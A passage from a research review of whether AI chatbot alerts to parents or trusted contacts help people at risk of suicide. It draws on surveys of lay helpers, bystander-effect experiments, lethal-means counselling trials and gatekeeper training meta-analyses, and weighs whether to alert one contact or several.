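Some of the gap between 73% and 42% is probably exaggeration by supporters. When asked about mental health problems in general, supporters also played down their own dismissive remarks. Only 15% said they had told the person to get their act together, while 23% of people with a problem said they had heard it. But exaggeration does not explain the whole gap, because on suicide, people at risk reported less of everything than supporters did, including the discouraged remarks that supporters would leave out if they were trying to look good. A likely explanation is that the two groups were describing different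 situations. The supporters suspected a risk of suicide, whereas many of the people at risk may have had a supporter who never realised how bad things were.

If that is right, an alert could help by telling the supporter what they had missed, but it could also prompt more lectures about hurting the family. A pessimistic guess is that the parents using MMGuardian over-reported asking about suicide by as much as the whole Australian gap. In that case, the share who actually asked would be about 43% rather than 76%.

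*Helping actions given and received in response to suicide risk* (Nicholas, Pirkis and colleagues, 2019), an earlier telephone survey of 3,000 Australians, found that ordinary helpers were more likely to listen than to go with the person to get help. Among people who had supported a relative or close friend in severe distress, 97% said they listened without judgement and 61% said they helped make an appointment with a health professional, but only 39% went to an appointment with them and 19% called a crisis line. Of those who suspected suicidal thoughts, 40% asked about a plan, while 78% talked about the hurt that suicide would cause.

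Lay responders are good at keeping someone company but less good at steps that feel intrusive or official. An alert that reads only "check in" encourages what most of them would do anyway.

About 90% of people who got help from a non-professional still rated it helpful or extremely helpful, even though 60% had been told that their suicide would hurt their family and friends. So a parent or friend can do some good without following the guidelines perfectly. But the survey asked only about the most helpful person, which makes a high rating likely. Among people with suicidal thoughts, 44% had no help from a friend, relative or other non-professional. Only 12% of the people contacted agreed to take part, and those with good experiences of giving or getting help may have been more willing.

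Replies that minimise the problem are common, and people who have been suicidal often object to them. *Receiving support for mental health problems from family and friends* (Morgan, Wright and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,116 adults in four countries who had recently been helped with a mental health problem, most often by a partner. Thirty-six per cent said their helper had tried to cheer them up by saying that things didn't seem that bad, and 14% said their helper had told them to get their act together. Of the 517 who had had suicidal thoughts, 47% said their helper asked about those thoughts.

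People who received more of the recommended actions also reported more benefit. The correlation was 0.37 with improvement in their mental health, 0.39 with feeling closer to the helper, and 0.49 with crediting the helper for getting them to a mental health professional. These moderate correlations fit the idea that good support leads to care, but they don't prove it, because the same person rated both the support and the benefit in one sitting. Someone who recovered, or who loves the helper, may remember the help as better than it was. People whose friends ignored them altogether could not take part.

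Teenagers give mixed accounts of how their parents react. In *Facilitators and Barriers of Adolescent Self‐Disclosure Across Different Confidants*, adolescents who told others about distressing matters mostly described supportive responses, including from caregivers. In *The dynamic developmental process of adolescent non-suicidal self-injury disclosure*, an interview study of self-harm without suicidal intent, mothers often reacted with anxiety and criticism. Fathers seemed more lenient, but that finding is based on three remarks.

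These studies apply only partly to AI alerts. Someone who confides in a friend has usually picked a friend she expects to be kind, and is ready for the conversation. An adult who nominates a trusted contact picks the person but not the moment, and a teenager with a linked account may have chosen neither. *The Relationship Between Family Dynamics and Help-Seeking and Disclosure of Adolescent Self-Harm*, which draws on a province-wide survey, suggests that young people in more troubled families are more reluctant to tell their parents about suicidal thoughts and more inclined to look for help online. If that includes chatbots, alerts may go disproportionately to families in which these conversations already go badly.

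### After the first few days

Parents can talk to a child within minutes of an alert. Finding a therapist or keeping medicines locked up takes longer, and the MMGuardian survey was done too early to measure either. Studies of families contacted by schools and hospitals follow people for longer, and their results are much less encouraging for getting care than for making homes safer.

The largest of these studies took place in schools in ten European countries and Israel. *Twelve-month service use, suicidality and mental health problems of European adolescents* (Kaess, Schnyder and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers screened 12,395 students in 2009 and 2010 and found 516 who reported a recent suicide attempt or serious suicidal thoughts. In most countries, the researchers phoned both the student and the parents to arrange an interview with a mental health professional. They reached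 almost 80% of the students, but only 38% attended the interview. Most of those who didn't attend were unwilling to, and fewer than 10% of refusals were because the student was already in contact with services.

A year later, 362 of these students completed another questionnaire. Only 12% had received medication, therapy or advice from a health professional since the screening. The share was 19% among those who had attended the interview and 8% among those who had not. Even among students the interviewer had referred for treatment, it was 25%.

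This result suggests that a phone call to a parent often doesn't lead to treatment. If a quarter of the 544 people whose alert recipients acted in the worked example saw a professional, the same share as among the referred students, 136 of the original 1,500 people at risk would reach care. The comparison is uncertain because the students could refuse help themselves, so the parents weren't responsible for every missed interview. Attitudes to therapy have probably also changed since 2010.

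Suicidality and depression fell over the year among students whether or not they attended the interview, and whether or not they received care. Screening tends to catch people at a bad moment, and many would feel better later whatever anyone did. A company that surveyed families a few months after an alert would probably find that most of the children had improved, but it would need a comparison group to tell how much of the improvement was due to the alert. Students who attended the interview did end the year with less depression and suicidality after Kaess and colleagues adjusted for how they started, but those students had chosen to attend, so the interview may not explain the difference.

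Parents seem much more willing to lock up medicines and guns. At a children's hospital in Colorado, clinicians spent about five minutes advising parents of suicidal 12- to 17-year-olds before they went home, and offered each family a free lock box. For *Lethal Means Counseling for Parents of Youth Seeking Emergency Care for Suicidality*, Runyan, Becker and colleagues (2016) interviewed 114 of these parents by phone, nearly all within three months of the visit. The share who kept all their medicines locked had risen from under 10% to 76%. Of the 33 with guns, 22 had kept them all locked before the visit, and all 33 said they did so afterwards.

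Those numbers probably overstate how much the advice helped. The hospital reached only 55% of the parents it had advised, and parents answering a call from their child's hospital know which answer it wants. There was also no comparison group, and a night in an emergency department might persuade many parents to lock the medicine cabinet without advice.

In a trial reported in *Changes in Firearm and Medication Storage Practices in Homes of Youths*, Miller, Salhi and colleagues (2020) introduced similar advice at four hospitals at different times, so that families who came before the change served as the comparison. They surveyed 575 caregivers two weeks after a visit. The odds that a caregiver had improved medicine storage were three times as high once a hospital had adopted the advice, and twice as high after the researchers allowed for changes over time. The apparent benefit for guns disappeared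 after the same adjustment, but only 208 of the caregivers owned guns and the estimate was very imprecise.

Ketabchi, Gittelman and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of cable lock distribution on firearm securement*, gave 200 gun-owning caregivers safety advice after their child's emergency mental health evaluation, and also gave half of them two gun locks. Four weeks later, 97% of those given only advice and 99% of those also given locks reported that all their guns were secure. Most of the guns were already secure at the start, so the locks could make little difference. The share of homes with all medicines locked up rose more, from 43–44% to 87% in both groups. Everyone got the advice, so the trial can't separate the effect of the advice from that of the emergency visit, and about a third of the caregivers did not answer the second survey. Another trial, cited in *Safety Planning for Youth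 in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk*, found that locks with advice worked better than advice alone, but the follow-up was only seven days later.

At face value, the hospital parents did far more than the parents who used MMGuardian, only about a third of whom secured dangerous items. The difference may partly reflect how it was measured, because a parent who had locked everything away after an earlier scare had nothing left to do. Still, the hospital parents had just sat through a frightening evaluation, heard one specific instruction from a clinician and, in Colorado, gone home with the box they needed to follow it. A phone alert provides none of this unless someone adds it. None of these studies shows whether parents still kept the items locked up a year later.

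According to *Parents of Adolescents Who Experience Suicidal Phenomena*, a review of research on parents' experiences, many parents were slow to respond because they misjudged how serious their child's behaviour was. Some put it down to an accident, manipulation or puberty. Others resisted safety precautions, did not know where to find support, or discounted a warning from a service that had raised concerns. One Colorado parent turned down a lock box because the child "will break into anything".

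A better-worded alert might help a parent who doesn't know where to get help. It would help less if the parent has decided that his daughter is being dramatic, and it wouldn't shorten a six-month waiting list.

Burke's team is now trying to provide some of the missing help. MRI's *Helping Parents Navigate Child Suicide Risk*, an account by the institute that funded the survey, describes a programme that would start when a parent subscribes to MMGuardian and provide resources after later alerts. Burke told Varney that parents would first complete a self-guided session of 15 to 30 minutes, then get short reminders of the skills it taught at useful moments, such as just after an alert. MMGuardian hopes to build the tool into its app.

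The timing makes sense because parents can learn more when they are calm than in the five minutes after a frightening message. The researchers have a grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health to develop and test the programme. They plan to measure whether parents respond more supportively and make their homes safer, and whether the young people report fewer suicidal thoughts.

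## Experiments on why bystanders do or do not help

About a quarter of the worried parents in the MMGuardian survey did not ask their child about suicide, even after an alert. Social psychologists have studied this kind of gap between knowing and acting since the 1960s, mostly by staging emergencies in front of strangers. Their results apply only partly to a father reading an email about his daughter, but they show where people tend to stall before helping and are relevant to whether a company should alert one person or several.

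### Five decisions before anyone helps

The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley proposed that a bystander makes a series of decisions before helping. According to EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology*, the bystander must notice the event, see it as an emergency, accept responsibility for acting, decide how to help, and decide whether to go ahead. An alert settles some of these decisions for the recipient.

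| Decision | What an alert settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the event | Nearly everything, once the recipient reads it | Whether they read it in time |
| See it as an emergency | That self-harm came up | Whether it was a passing thought or a plan for tonight |
| Take responsibility | That the company has told this person | Whether someone else is already dealing with it |
| Know how to help | Where to find guidance and helplines | What to say to this particular person |
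| Act | Nothing | Everything |

Alerts help most with noticing that someone is at risk, which many parents would otherwise fail to do. They do less than one might expect to make the recipient feel responsible for helping. A father who is the only recipient may still assume that his daughter's therapist knows, or that OpenAI has contacted someone more qualified. He may even think of ChatGPT as another bystander, since it was already talking to her and presumably gave her a hotline number. No one has tested whether people who receive these alerts shift responsibility onto the AI system in this way.

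### The staged seizure

The best-known experiment followed newspaper reports that 38 people had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York without helping. Those reports later turned out to be exaggerated. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, suspected that the number of witnesses was itself one reason people didn't help.

In one experiment, each participant, a student at New York University, sat alone in a room and expected to discuss college life over an intercom with students in other rooms. All the other voices were recordings. One was of a student who mentioned that he was prone to seizures. When his turn came again, he began to stammer, asked for help, said he was going to die and choked. His microphone cut off about two minutes after he started speaking. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the real student could not find out what anyone else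 was doing.

The table covers the 52 women in the main comparison. Its last column shows the chance that at least one of *n* bystanders helps, calculated with Darley and Latané's formula, 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, where P is the chance that each one helps.

| Other bystanders the student believed were listening | Students | Reported the seizure before the voice cut off | Average time to report | Chance that at least one bystander would report by then |
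|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

Each student was much less likely to help if she thought others could, but the victim's chance of getting help by the end of the seizure hardly changed. With five bystanders, it would be 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. He would have waited longer, though, because about half of the lone bystanders had reported the seizure after 45 seconds, while nobody in a group of five would have. These estimates are also imprecise because few students were tested. In the five-bystander condition, four of 13 helped, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 60%.

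Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané concluded that these students had never decided against helping and were still torn about what to do. No student who waited more than three minutes ever reported the emergency. If people who receive alerts behave similarly, a father who has done nothing after an hour may be frightened rather than unconcerned, and giving him one specific first step might help more than telling him how serious the matter is.

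The results show that the presence of other listeners affected students in the larger groups, although the students said afterwards that it had made no difference. If a company asked its users whether they would act less readily when a second person got the same alert, they would probably say no, and the company shouldn't rely on that answer.

### Diffusion, other people's calm, and embarrassment

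Other bystanders can discourage a person from helping in several ways. In diffusion of responsibility, the person feels less responsible for helping, which requires only the belief that someone else could act. Other people's calm can also mislead, but only if the person can see them. Someone who is unsure whether something is an emergency may see that everyone looks calm and conclude that it isn't one, though the others may be making the same mistake. People may also fear embarrassing themselves by overreacting in front of an audience.

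The seizure experiment isolates diffusion of responsibility fairly well, because the students couldn't see or hear how anyone else was reacting. Some worried about making fools of themselves, but that worry applied to lone bystanders too.

Stalder (2008), in *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers*, used this distinction to reanalyse experiments that Latané and Nida had reviewed in 1981. In experiments that separated bystanders, such as the seizure experiment, lone bystanders helped 82% of the time, while at least one member of a group would have helped 89% of the time. Victims did not benefit from extra bystanders in real groups whose members could see each other. They got help from 61% of lone bystanders, 51% of pairs and 58% of groups of five. In both settings, each individual became less likely to help as the group grew.

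This suggests that diffusion of responsibility alone usually doesn't cancel out the benefit of having more potential helpers, and that seeing others do nothing reduces helping more. The comparison is imperfect because the 89% comes from the same formula as before, which assumes that bystanders decide independently. The two sets of experiments may also have differed in other ways.

Three friends who each get an alert at home are like the separated bystanders. This is no longer true if they start a group chat and one of them calms the others by writing that their friend is always like this. The person at risk can also have this effect. A daughter who looks cheerful at breakfast gives her father a reason to think the alert was a mistake, although she may be hiding how she feels.

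Someone who receives an alert alone may also feel embarrassed, because they may dread how the person at risk will react. People seem to prefer ways of helping that avoid a confrontation. Social Work Today (2015) reported an experiment in which students could witness bullying in a chat room. Only 10% of those who noticed it confronted the bully online or helped the victim, but nearly 70% later gave the bully or the chat room a bad review. A bad review is a weak form of help, but the gap suggests that an alert could usefully offer an easier first step, such as calling a helpline for advice before talking to the person at risk. An alert may also reduce embarrassment by giving a hesitant friend a reason to raise the subject, though both ideas are only plausible guesses.

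### Danger, friends and real streets

On average, experiments support the bystander effect. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from experiments with more than 7,700 participants. The presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations. By a standard conversion, if 50% of people would help when alone, about 35% would help when others were present.

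The bystander effect was weaker in dangerous situations. In an earlier experiment led by Fischer, described in The Psychologist, participants watched a man turn aggressive toward a woman in a video, either alone or beside an actor who shrugged and said they didn't want to get involved. When the man was small, 50% of lone participants went to help the woman, but only 6% of those sitting with the actor did. When he was large and threatening, the figures were 44% and 40%.

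Fischer and colleagues argue that this happens because people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and feel more aroused by it. Their explanation depends on how clear and alarming the situation seems to the bystander. A short email saying that something may be related to self-harm could describe a deadly risk and still feel like an administrative notice, so recipients may not resist the bystander effect even though suicide is obviously dangerous.

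The effect was also weaker when the bystanders knew each other. In *The Responsive Bystander*, Levine and Crowther (2008) found that a larger group discouraged people from intervening in a street violence scenario when the bystanders were strangers, but encouraged it when they were friends. This is encouraging for alerts sent to several relatives. But Fischer and colleagues found that the reduction in the effect depended partly on bystanders being able to support each other physically, which people reading emailed alerts in different towns cannot do.

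*Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence* compared 806 people in Spain who imagined being the only witness to an assault with 752 who imagined that others were there too. Those who imagined other witnesses felt slightly less responsible, but their stated willingness to help the victim or call the police barely changed. The study measured intentions rather than actions, and because nearly everyone intends to help, there was little room for a difference to appear.

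Recordings of real incidents avoid that problem. In *Would I Be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) analysed security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster in England, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of them. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and nearly four stepped in. Each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would help by about 10%.

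The footage undermines the popular belief that crowds usually do nothing, but it doesn't refute the bystander effect, because it can't show how often the same people would have stepped in alone. Philpot and colleagues counted mild actions such as a calming gesture, which raises the total, but the recordings had no sound, so the count missed anyone who only shouted. All the incidents took place in city centres, where bystanders could see a fight and watch others join in. When a teenager is in danger in her bedroom, there is no crowd to see it, and her father has to imagine the emergency from a few words.

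### Messages sent to several people at once

Experiments with online messages more closely resemble the situation of someone who receives an alert, although the requests have mostly been trivial. In a study that Patrick Markey published in 2000, a researcher entered 400 chat rooms and asked how to look up a user's profile. *Electronic Helping Behavior* (Blair, Thompson and Wuensch, 2005) reports that the answer took longer to arrive when more people were present, but that this pattern nearly disappeared when the researcher addressed one person by name. Markey did not assign the size of the chat rooms at random, so busier rooms may have differed in other ways.

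In an experiment, Blair and colleagues emailed 400 graduate students from the account of a supposed fellow student who couldn't find the library's website, and varied how many other people appeared to have received the message. The reply rate was 38% among students who appeared to be the only recipient, 33% with one other recipient, and 14% with either 14 or 49 others. The small drop with one other recipient could easily be chance, so the experiment gives little reason to avoid adding a second recipient, though it does give reason to avoid mass mailing. Even so, someone who emailed 15 students would be more likely to get at least one answer (about 90%, by the formula above) than someone who emailed one (38%).

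An earlier study with the same group sizes found no difference in replies to a survey request. Blair and colleagues suggest that people assume any survey goes to many others, even if only their own name appears on it. People might assume the same about an automated alert emailed by a company with a billion users. Naming both the recipient and the person at risk should help, but only if the message makes clear whether anyone else has received it.

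Wording may also matter. Scaffidi Abbate, Misuraca and colleagues (2022), in *Prosocial priming and bystander effect in an online context*, emailed 175 Italian students a request for lecture slides. When the sender said her thesis was about obesity, 36% of lone recipients sent the slides, compared with 13% of those who saw 14 other names. When she said it was about altruism and wrote warmly about solidarity, 39% of lone recipients and 43% of those who saw other names sent them. The researchers think the altruism email brought helpful ideas to mind. A simpler explanation is that it was longer and made the sender more likeable. Each group had only about 40 to 50 students, so the result needs repeating.

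What recipients know about each other may matter more than how many there are. *Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect* (2016), by Kyle Thomas of Harvard University and colleagues, tested this in a game with real money. As Jarrett (2016) describes in *The Bystander Effect is about more than the diffusion of responsibility*, more than 2,000 players imagined running market stalls that earned them a dollar a day. Sometimes the market manager needed one of them to help, which would cost the helper half a day's earnings. If nobody helped, everyone lost a dollar.

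When a loudspeaker announced the problem to everyone, players in groups of five helped less often than players in pairs. Players who learned of it privately, and knew that the others had not heard, helped more. Players helped less when they knew that the others had heard and were unaware that they knew too, because a player can then stay quiet and expect someone else to help. Thomas and colleagues conclude that bystanders make strategic guesses about each other, rather than simply feeling less responsible as the group grows.

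If this carries over to families, a company should avoid telling a mother that the father has received an alert while leaving him unaware that she has too, because she would then have a good reason to leave the response to him. But a mother whose son may be suicidal has far more at stake than fifty cents, and she may not trust anyone else to respond.

Closeness seems to change people's choices. In *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Krueger, Ullrich and Chen (2016) asked 250 Swiss students to imagine that they and another person would each get two electric shocks unless one of them volunteered to take a single shock. A purely selfish player would volunteer half the time, but 68% volunteered when they imagined the other player as a superficial acquaintance, and 87% when they imagined the person closest to them. Two devoted parents may therefore be more likely to both go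 and help than to both do nothing.

Private chat groups complicate the classic account. In *Should I Speak or Should I Go?*, Josupeit (2026) asked 1,090 German-speaking adults to imagine that someone had posted a racist meme in a chat group. They were more inclined to object in a group of close friends, and whether the other members had reacted or stayed silent made no significant difference. *Factors influencing negative cyber-bystander behavior*, a review of research on online aggression, found contradictory results on whether the presence of others makes people passive. Silence may therefore be less harmful in a family chat than among strangers in a laboratory, but this evidence is too weak to rely on.

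### Training people to step in

Schools and universities have tried to overcome these obstacles with courses that teach students to intervene when they see a risk of sexual violence. A Campbell review by Kettrey, Marx and Tanner-Smith (2019) combined 27 studies of these courses. Participants reported intervening more often over the following months, but the difference had faded by six months. The review found no evidence that participants became less likely to commit sexual violence themselves.

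That last result provides little evidence about whether the extra interventions protected anyone. A student who walks a drunk friend home may prevent an assault by somebody else, but a survey of the student's own behaviour wouldn't detect that. Measuring the protection requires counting violence across a whole community.

In a 2017 trial, Coker and colleagues tested Green Dot, a programme that combines talks for a whole school with more intensive training for influential students. They randomly assigned 26 high schools in Kentucky either to receive the programme or to carry on as usual, and surveyed students anonymously each year. Students in the Green Dot schools reported less sexual violence in the third and fourth years. The results depend on what students were willing to admit, and a programme that makes violence less acceptable might also make people less willing to report committing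 it. But victims reported less violence too, so that is less likely to explain the whole difference.

The Campbell review found that bystander training helped people take responsibility and know how to intervene, but did little or nothing to help them notice sexual assault. An alert has roughly the opposite strengths, so the two might work well together. But Green Dot may also have worked by changing what a whole school considered normal, which a company can't reproduce by training one parent. Suicide-prevention courses raise the same question of whether more helping leads to less harm.

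### One contact or several

OpenAI alerts one linked parent or one trusted contact. This leaves little doubt about who should act, but if that person is asleep or is the reason the user is in danger, no one else gets the alert.

The worked example can roughly illustrate the trade-off. At its assumed rates for arrival, reading and acting, a single contact acts on about 50% of true alerts (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7). If the company instead alerted two people and told each about the other, and the average effect that Fischer and colleagues found applied here, the share of readers who act would drop from 70% to about 55%. Each contact would then act on about 40% of true alerts. If the two contacts' outcomes were independent, at least one would act on about 64% of true alerts, and the number of people helped would rise from 327 to about 413.

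Assuming independence can overstate the benefit of alerting a second person, since two parents in one bedroom may both sleep through an alert. But even if both contacts always read the alert or both always missed it, at least one would still act in about 58% of cases. With independent contacts, alerting two people would be worse than alerting one only if the share of readers who act fell from 70% to below about 41%. Adding one other bystander caused smaller proportional drops in helping, from 85% to 62% in the seizure experiment and from 38% to 33% in the library experiment.

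The case for a second contact is therefore fairly strong if the only goal is for someone to act, but it weakens when the drawbacks are considered. Every false alarm would reach two people, and a user willing to nominate one friend may not want to nominate two. Two frightened relatives can also give contradictory advice or turn up together and overwhelm the person at risk.

Alerting people in sequence could keep most of the benefit with fewer drawbacks. The company would alert one named contact and ask them to confirm that they are getting in touch with the person at risk. If they did not confirm within, say, ten minutes, the company would alert a second contact and explain that the first had not responded. The second contact would then have no reason to assume that someone else was handling it. In the MMGuardian survey, about 70% of parents opened the alert within five minutes, so if ordinary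 recipients were as quick, the second contact would often not need to be alerted. However, some people would confirm and then do nothing, and a ten-minute delay could matter in the most urgent cases.

A backup contact doesn't solve the problem if the first contact is unsuitable, because an abusive father might confirm the alert at once. Users need a way to exclude particular people, which is easier to arrange for adults than for teenagers whose parents control the linked account.

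If a company alerts two people together, it could reduce confusion by giving them different tasks. *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* uses a laboratory game about reclaiming stolen money to argue that responsibility diffuses less when people can see that one of them is better placed to act. An alert could ask the parent at home to go to the child and the parent at work to phone a helpline. The company would need to know where each parent was, and many families would reasonably refuse to share that.

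No experiment described here tested what happens when an AI system alerts two people that a relative is at risk of suicide. A company could run one with adults who had nominated two contacts and agreed to take part. It would randomly choose whether to alert both contacts at once or one after the other, then ask the person at risk how soon anyone got in touch and whether it helped.

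## Trials of gatekeeper training: what changes in the people trained

A father who accepts that he must respond to the alert may still not know what to say to his daughter. Gatekeeper courses try to teach people what to say. Researchers have tested these courses for decades, mostly on school staff and others who meet many people through their work. Trainees usually know more and feel much more confident afterwards, but their behaviour changes far less.

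### What a one-hour course teaches

Question, Persuade, Refer (QPR), one of the best-known courses, has reached millions of people. *Does Practice Make Perfect?* (Cross, Seaburn and colleagues, 2011) describes the version that a school district in upstate New York gave to staff and parents. A trainer lectures on how common suicide is, the myths about it and the warning signs. The group then watches a ten-minute video of people who have experienced suicide in their families, schools or neighbourhoods. Trainees can ask questions, and they take home a booklet and a wallet card listing the steps and places to get help.

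The Question, Persuade, Refer (QPR) course is named after its three steps. A father who has taken it would first ask his daughter directly whether she is thinking of killing herself. If she is, he would listen and try to persuade her to accept help. He would then refer her to a specific person or service, which works better than telling her to "see someone".

The wording of a question about suicide risk matters. Cross and colleagues tested trainees on actors who played suicidal students. If the trainee asked whether the student wanted to hurt herself, the script had her reply that she didn't want to cut herself and just wanted it all to be over. She did not confirm that she wanted to die unless the trainee asked about suicide. If an alert mentions only self-harm, a parent who repeats its wording might get a truthful "no" from a teenager who is planning to kill herself.

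*The Effects of Suicide Prevention Gatekeeper Training on Behavioral Intention* (Spafford, 2023), a doctoral dissertation, distinguishes *designated* gatekeepers from *emergent* ones. Designated gatekeepers are professionals, such as doctors and therapists, whose training covers the care of suicidal people. Emergent gatekeepers, such as teachers, clergy and coaches, don't have that training but end up supporting someone anyway. Relatives and friends who get AI alerts belong in this second group. Designated gatekeepers need to learn how to screen patients and manage their risk, whereas a course like QPR mainly teaches people to get someone to a professional.

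Referral depends on a professional being available. Quinnett (2023), who devised QPR, concedes in *The Certified QPR Pathfinder Training Program* that the services to which gatekeepers refer people are often understaffed, poorly trained in suicide risk or missing altogether.

### From knowledge to behaviour

Studies of these courses use different questionnaires, so reviewers convert the results to a common scale, the *effect size* (often written *d*). This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary.

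For example, Chakouch, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The Web-Based Recognise and Respond Gatekeeper Training Program*, measured confidence on a scale from 6 to 30. The average score of people who took a new online course rose from 20.2 to 24.6, and the standard deviation at the start was about 4.5. Dividing the gain by the standard deviation (4.4 ÷ 4.5) gives an effect size of about 1. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 1 means that the average person after training scores higher than about 84% of people did before it. With an effect of 0.1, that figure is 54%.

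Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, together cover outcomes ranging from knowledge to helping behaviour. *Gatekeeper training for suicide prevention* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) combined 16 randomised trials. A journal article by Spafford, McWhirter Boisen and colleagues (2024), based on a dissertation, combined 43 studies with 21,720 participants and measured how much people changed from before to after training.

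| Outcome | Meta-analysis | Right after training | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Liu and colleagues | 0.72 | 0.64 at one to five months, 0.25 after that |
| Self-efficacy (confidence) | Liu and colleagues | 0.73 | |
| Intention to help | Spafford and colleagues | 1.03 | 0.78 at short-term follow-up |
| Helping behaviour | Spafford and colleagues | | 0.33 at short-term follow-up, 0.22 at long-term |

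Training has less than half as much effect on behaviour as on intention at the same follow-up. Many people leave a course expecting to ask a suicidal person whether they are thinking about suicide, but then don't ask or never meet anyone they need to ask.

Even the effect on knowledge is uncertain. Results varied widely across the trials that Liu and colleagues pooled, and small trials with disappointing results may have gone unpublished. A standard correction for unpublished trials cut the estimate from 0.72 to 0.13, with a plausible range from −0.40 to 0.66. Such corrections are unreliable when trials differ this much, so the true effect is probably larger than 0.13, though it may be smaller than 0.72.

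Some effects also fade faster than others. In *The Long-Term Efficacy of Suicide Prevention Gatekeeper Training*, Holmes, Clacy and colleagues (2021) found that knowledge and confidence lasted best, although trainees had lost some knowledge after about six months. In four of the seven studies that tracked attitudes, these had returned to their starting level after an average of four to five months. Holmes and colleagues also concluded that training translated poorly into behaviour.

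### Why before-and-after studies flatter training

Most of the evidence on intention and behaviour comes from studies that compare trainees before and after a course, without an untrained group. This design tends to make training look more effective than it is. Trainees answer the second questionnaire minutes after hearing the answers, and they know what the trainer hopes to see. Some sign up because they are already worried about someone, and would have talked to that person anyway. Those who got little from the course may also be less likely to answer a survey months later.

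A randomised trial with an untrained group deals with the second problem, because both groups should include similar numbers of worried people. It doesn't stop trained people from exaggerating what they did, so researchers also need to watch them or check with someone else, as the Australian surveys of helpers and people at risk did.

Trials can also make training look less effective than it is, because someone who meets no suicidal person for six months has no chance to use what they learned. Trainees who receive an alert would have that chance, so training could change their behaviour more than it did in the trials.

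### A trial in 32 schools

The best-known randomised trial of QPR began in Cobb County, Georgia, in January 2004. *How Do School Staff Benefit from Gatekeeper Training in Suicide Prevention?* (Wyman, Brown and colleagues, 2023) describes its design. The trial included 32 middle and high schools, which had about 55,000 students between them. The researchers randomly chose half of the schools to get the training first, while the others waited. The 90-minute course was for every adult in the school. One counsellor in each school got more advanced training, and about half of the trained staff also took a refresher.

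The researchers surveyed a random sample of 342 staff and compared the two sets of schools after a year. *School-based gatekeeper training programmes in enhancing gatekeepers’ cognitions and behaviours* (Mo, Ko and Xin, 2018), a review of 14 studies, gives the effect sizes. Staff in the trained schools scored higher on a knowledge test (0.44), rated their own knowledge higher (0.74) and felt more confident (0.95). But the effects on asking students about suicide (0.11) and referring them (0.09) were small and not distinguishable from zero.

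Slides by Wyman and colleagues give a higher figure, 0.23, for both asking and other gatekeeper behaviour, but only among staff who had taken the course. About a quarter of staff in the schools that went first had not taken it. Those who did may have been keener to begin with, so the comparison of all staff is more trustworthy.

The benefit was concentrated among staff who were already asking students about suicide or distress before the course. More than three quarters of staff never asked a student about suicide at any point in the study. Training didn't make students more likely to confide in staff.

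Wyman and colleagues contrast two theories of how gatekeeper training might work, which they call surveillance and engagement. In the surveillance theory, students show warning signs and trained adults spot them, so a school should train as many adults as possible. In the engagement theory, many students hide their distress, and adults find out only if they have relationships in which students talk to them. The results fit the engagement theory better. Staff who gained more knowledge or better attitudes were no more likely to refer students a year later, but staff who already had close relationships with students and asked them about distress were more likely to do so.

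The students' own answers are consistent with this. Only 18% of those who had attempted suicide said they would talk to a counsellor at school if overwhelmed, compared with 38% of other students. An AI alert could help by telling an adult about a student who might never have approached one. But it can't create a relationship between them, and a parent whose daughter rarely talks to him may find the course's first question very hard to ask.

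The worked example gives a rough idea of what these effects would mean for alerts. If 70% of people who read an alert would act without training, an effect of 0.11 would raise the share to about 74% and the number of people helped from 327 to 345. An effect of 0.33, the before-and-after estimate for behaviour, would raise them to about 81% and 378. The real effect on alert recipients could lie outside this range because school staff, unlike alert recipients, had to find a student at risk before they could act.

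### Longer courses and clearer duties

A much larger trial in Yunfu, a relatively poor city in southern China, found a clear effect on behaviour. Chen, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Teacher Gatekeeper Skills for Suicide*, randomly assigned 84 schools, with about 4,100 head teachers in total, to an eight-session course or a waiting list. Specialists trained two or three mental health teachers from each school online, and those teachers then taught the course in person to the head teachers at their school. The sessions included role-play in threes, with one teacher as the gatekeeper, one as the student and one as an observer.

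| Reported by head teachers over 12 months | Trained schools | Waiting-list schools |
|---|---|---|
| Students identified as at risk | 2,096 | 1,335 |
| Share of those students whom the teacher talked to | 37% | 22% |
| Share whose parents or carers the teacher talked to | 37% | 22% |
| Share whom the teacher referred to professional help | 20% | 12% |

The groups were almost the same size, so these figures imply about 420 referrals from the trained teachers and 160 from the others. The effect on teachers' sense of competence fell by about half over the year, from 1.00 to 0.47.

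Teachers reported all these figures themselves, knowing whether they had taken the course, and nobody checked the figures against clinic records. Training may also have led teachers to label more students as at risk, including some who were not. Even so, exaggeration alone probably doesn't explain why reported referrals more than doubled.

The course was longer than QPR and included more practice, but the teachers also had more responsibility for particular students than many of the adults trained in Georgia. A Chinese head teacher is responsible for one class, oversees the students' mental health and talks to their parents. Provincial rules require schools to inform the parents of a student at obvious risk of suicide. In Georgia, the school trained everyone, including many adults with no particular student to look after. The named recipient of an alert is more like the Chinese head teacher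 in this respect, which is mildly encouraging.

A longer course doesn't guarantee a bigger change in behaviour. Plöderl, Fartacek and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of gatekeeper trainings from the Austrian national suicide prevention program*, studied 427 people who took a course lasting about eight hours. Six months later, their knowledge (effect size 0.60) and confidence (0.72 or more) were still well above their starting levels. The effects on asking about suicide, referring people and other helping behaviour were only 0.12 to 0.24, similar to those in earlier studies of gatekeeper training. These estimates are rough because the researchers could match only 91 people's answers to their earlier ones.

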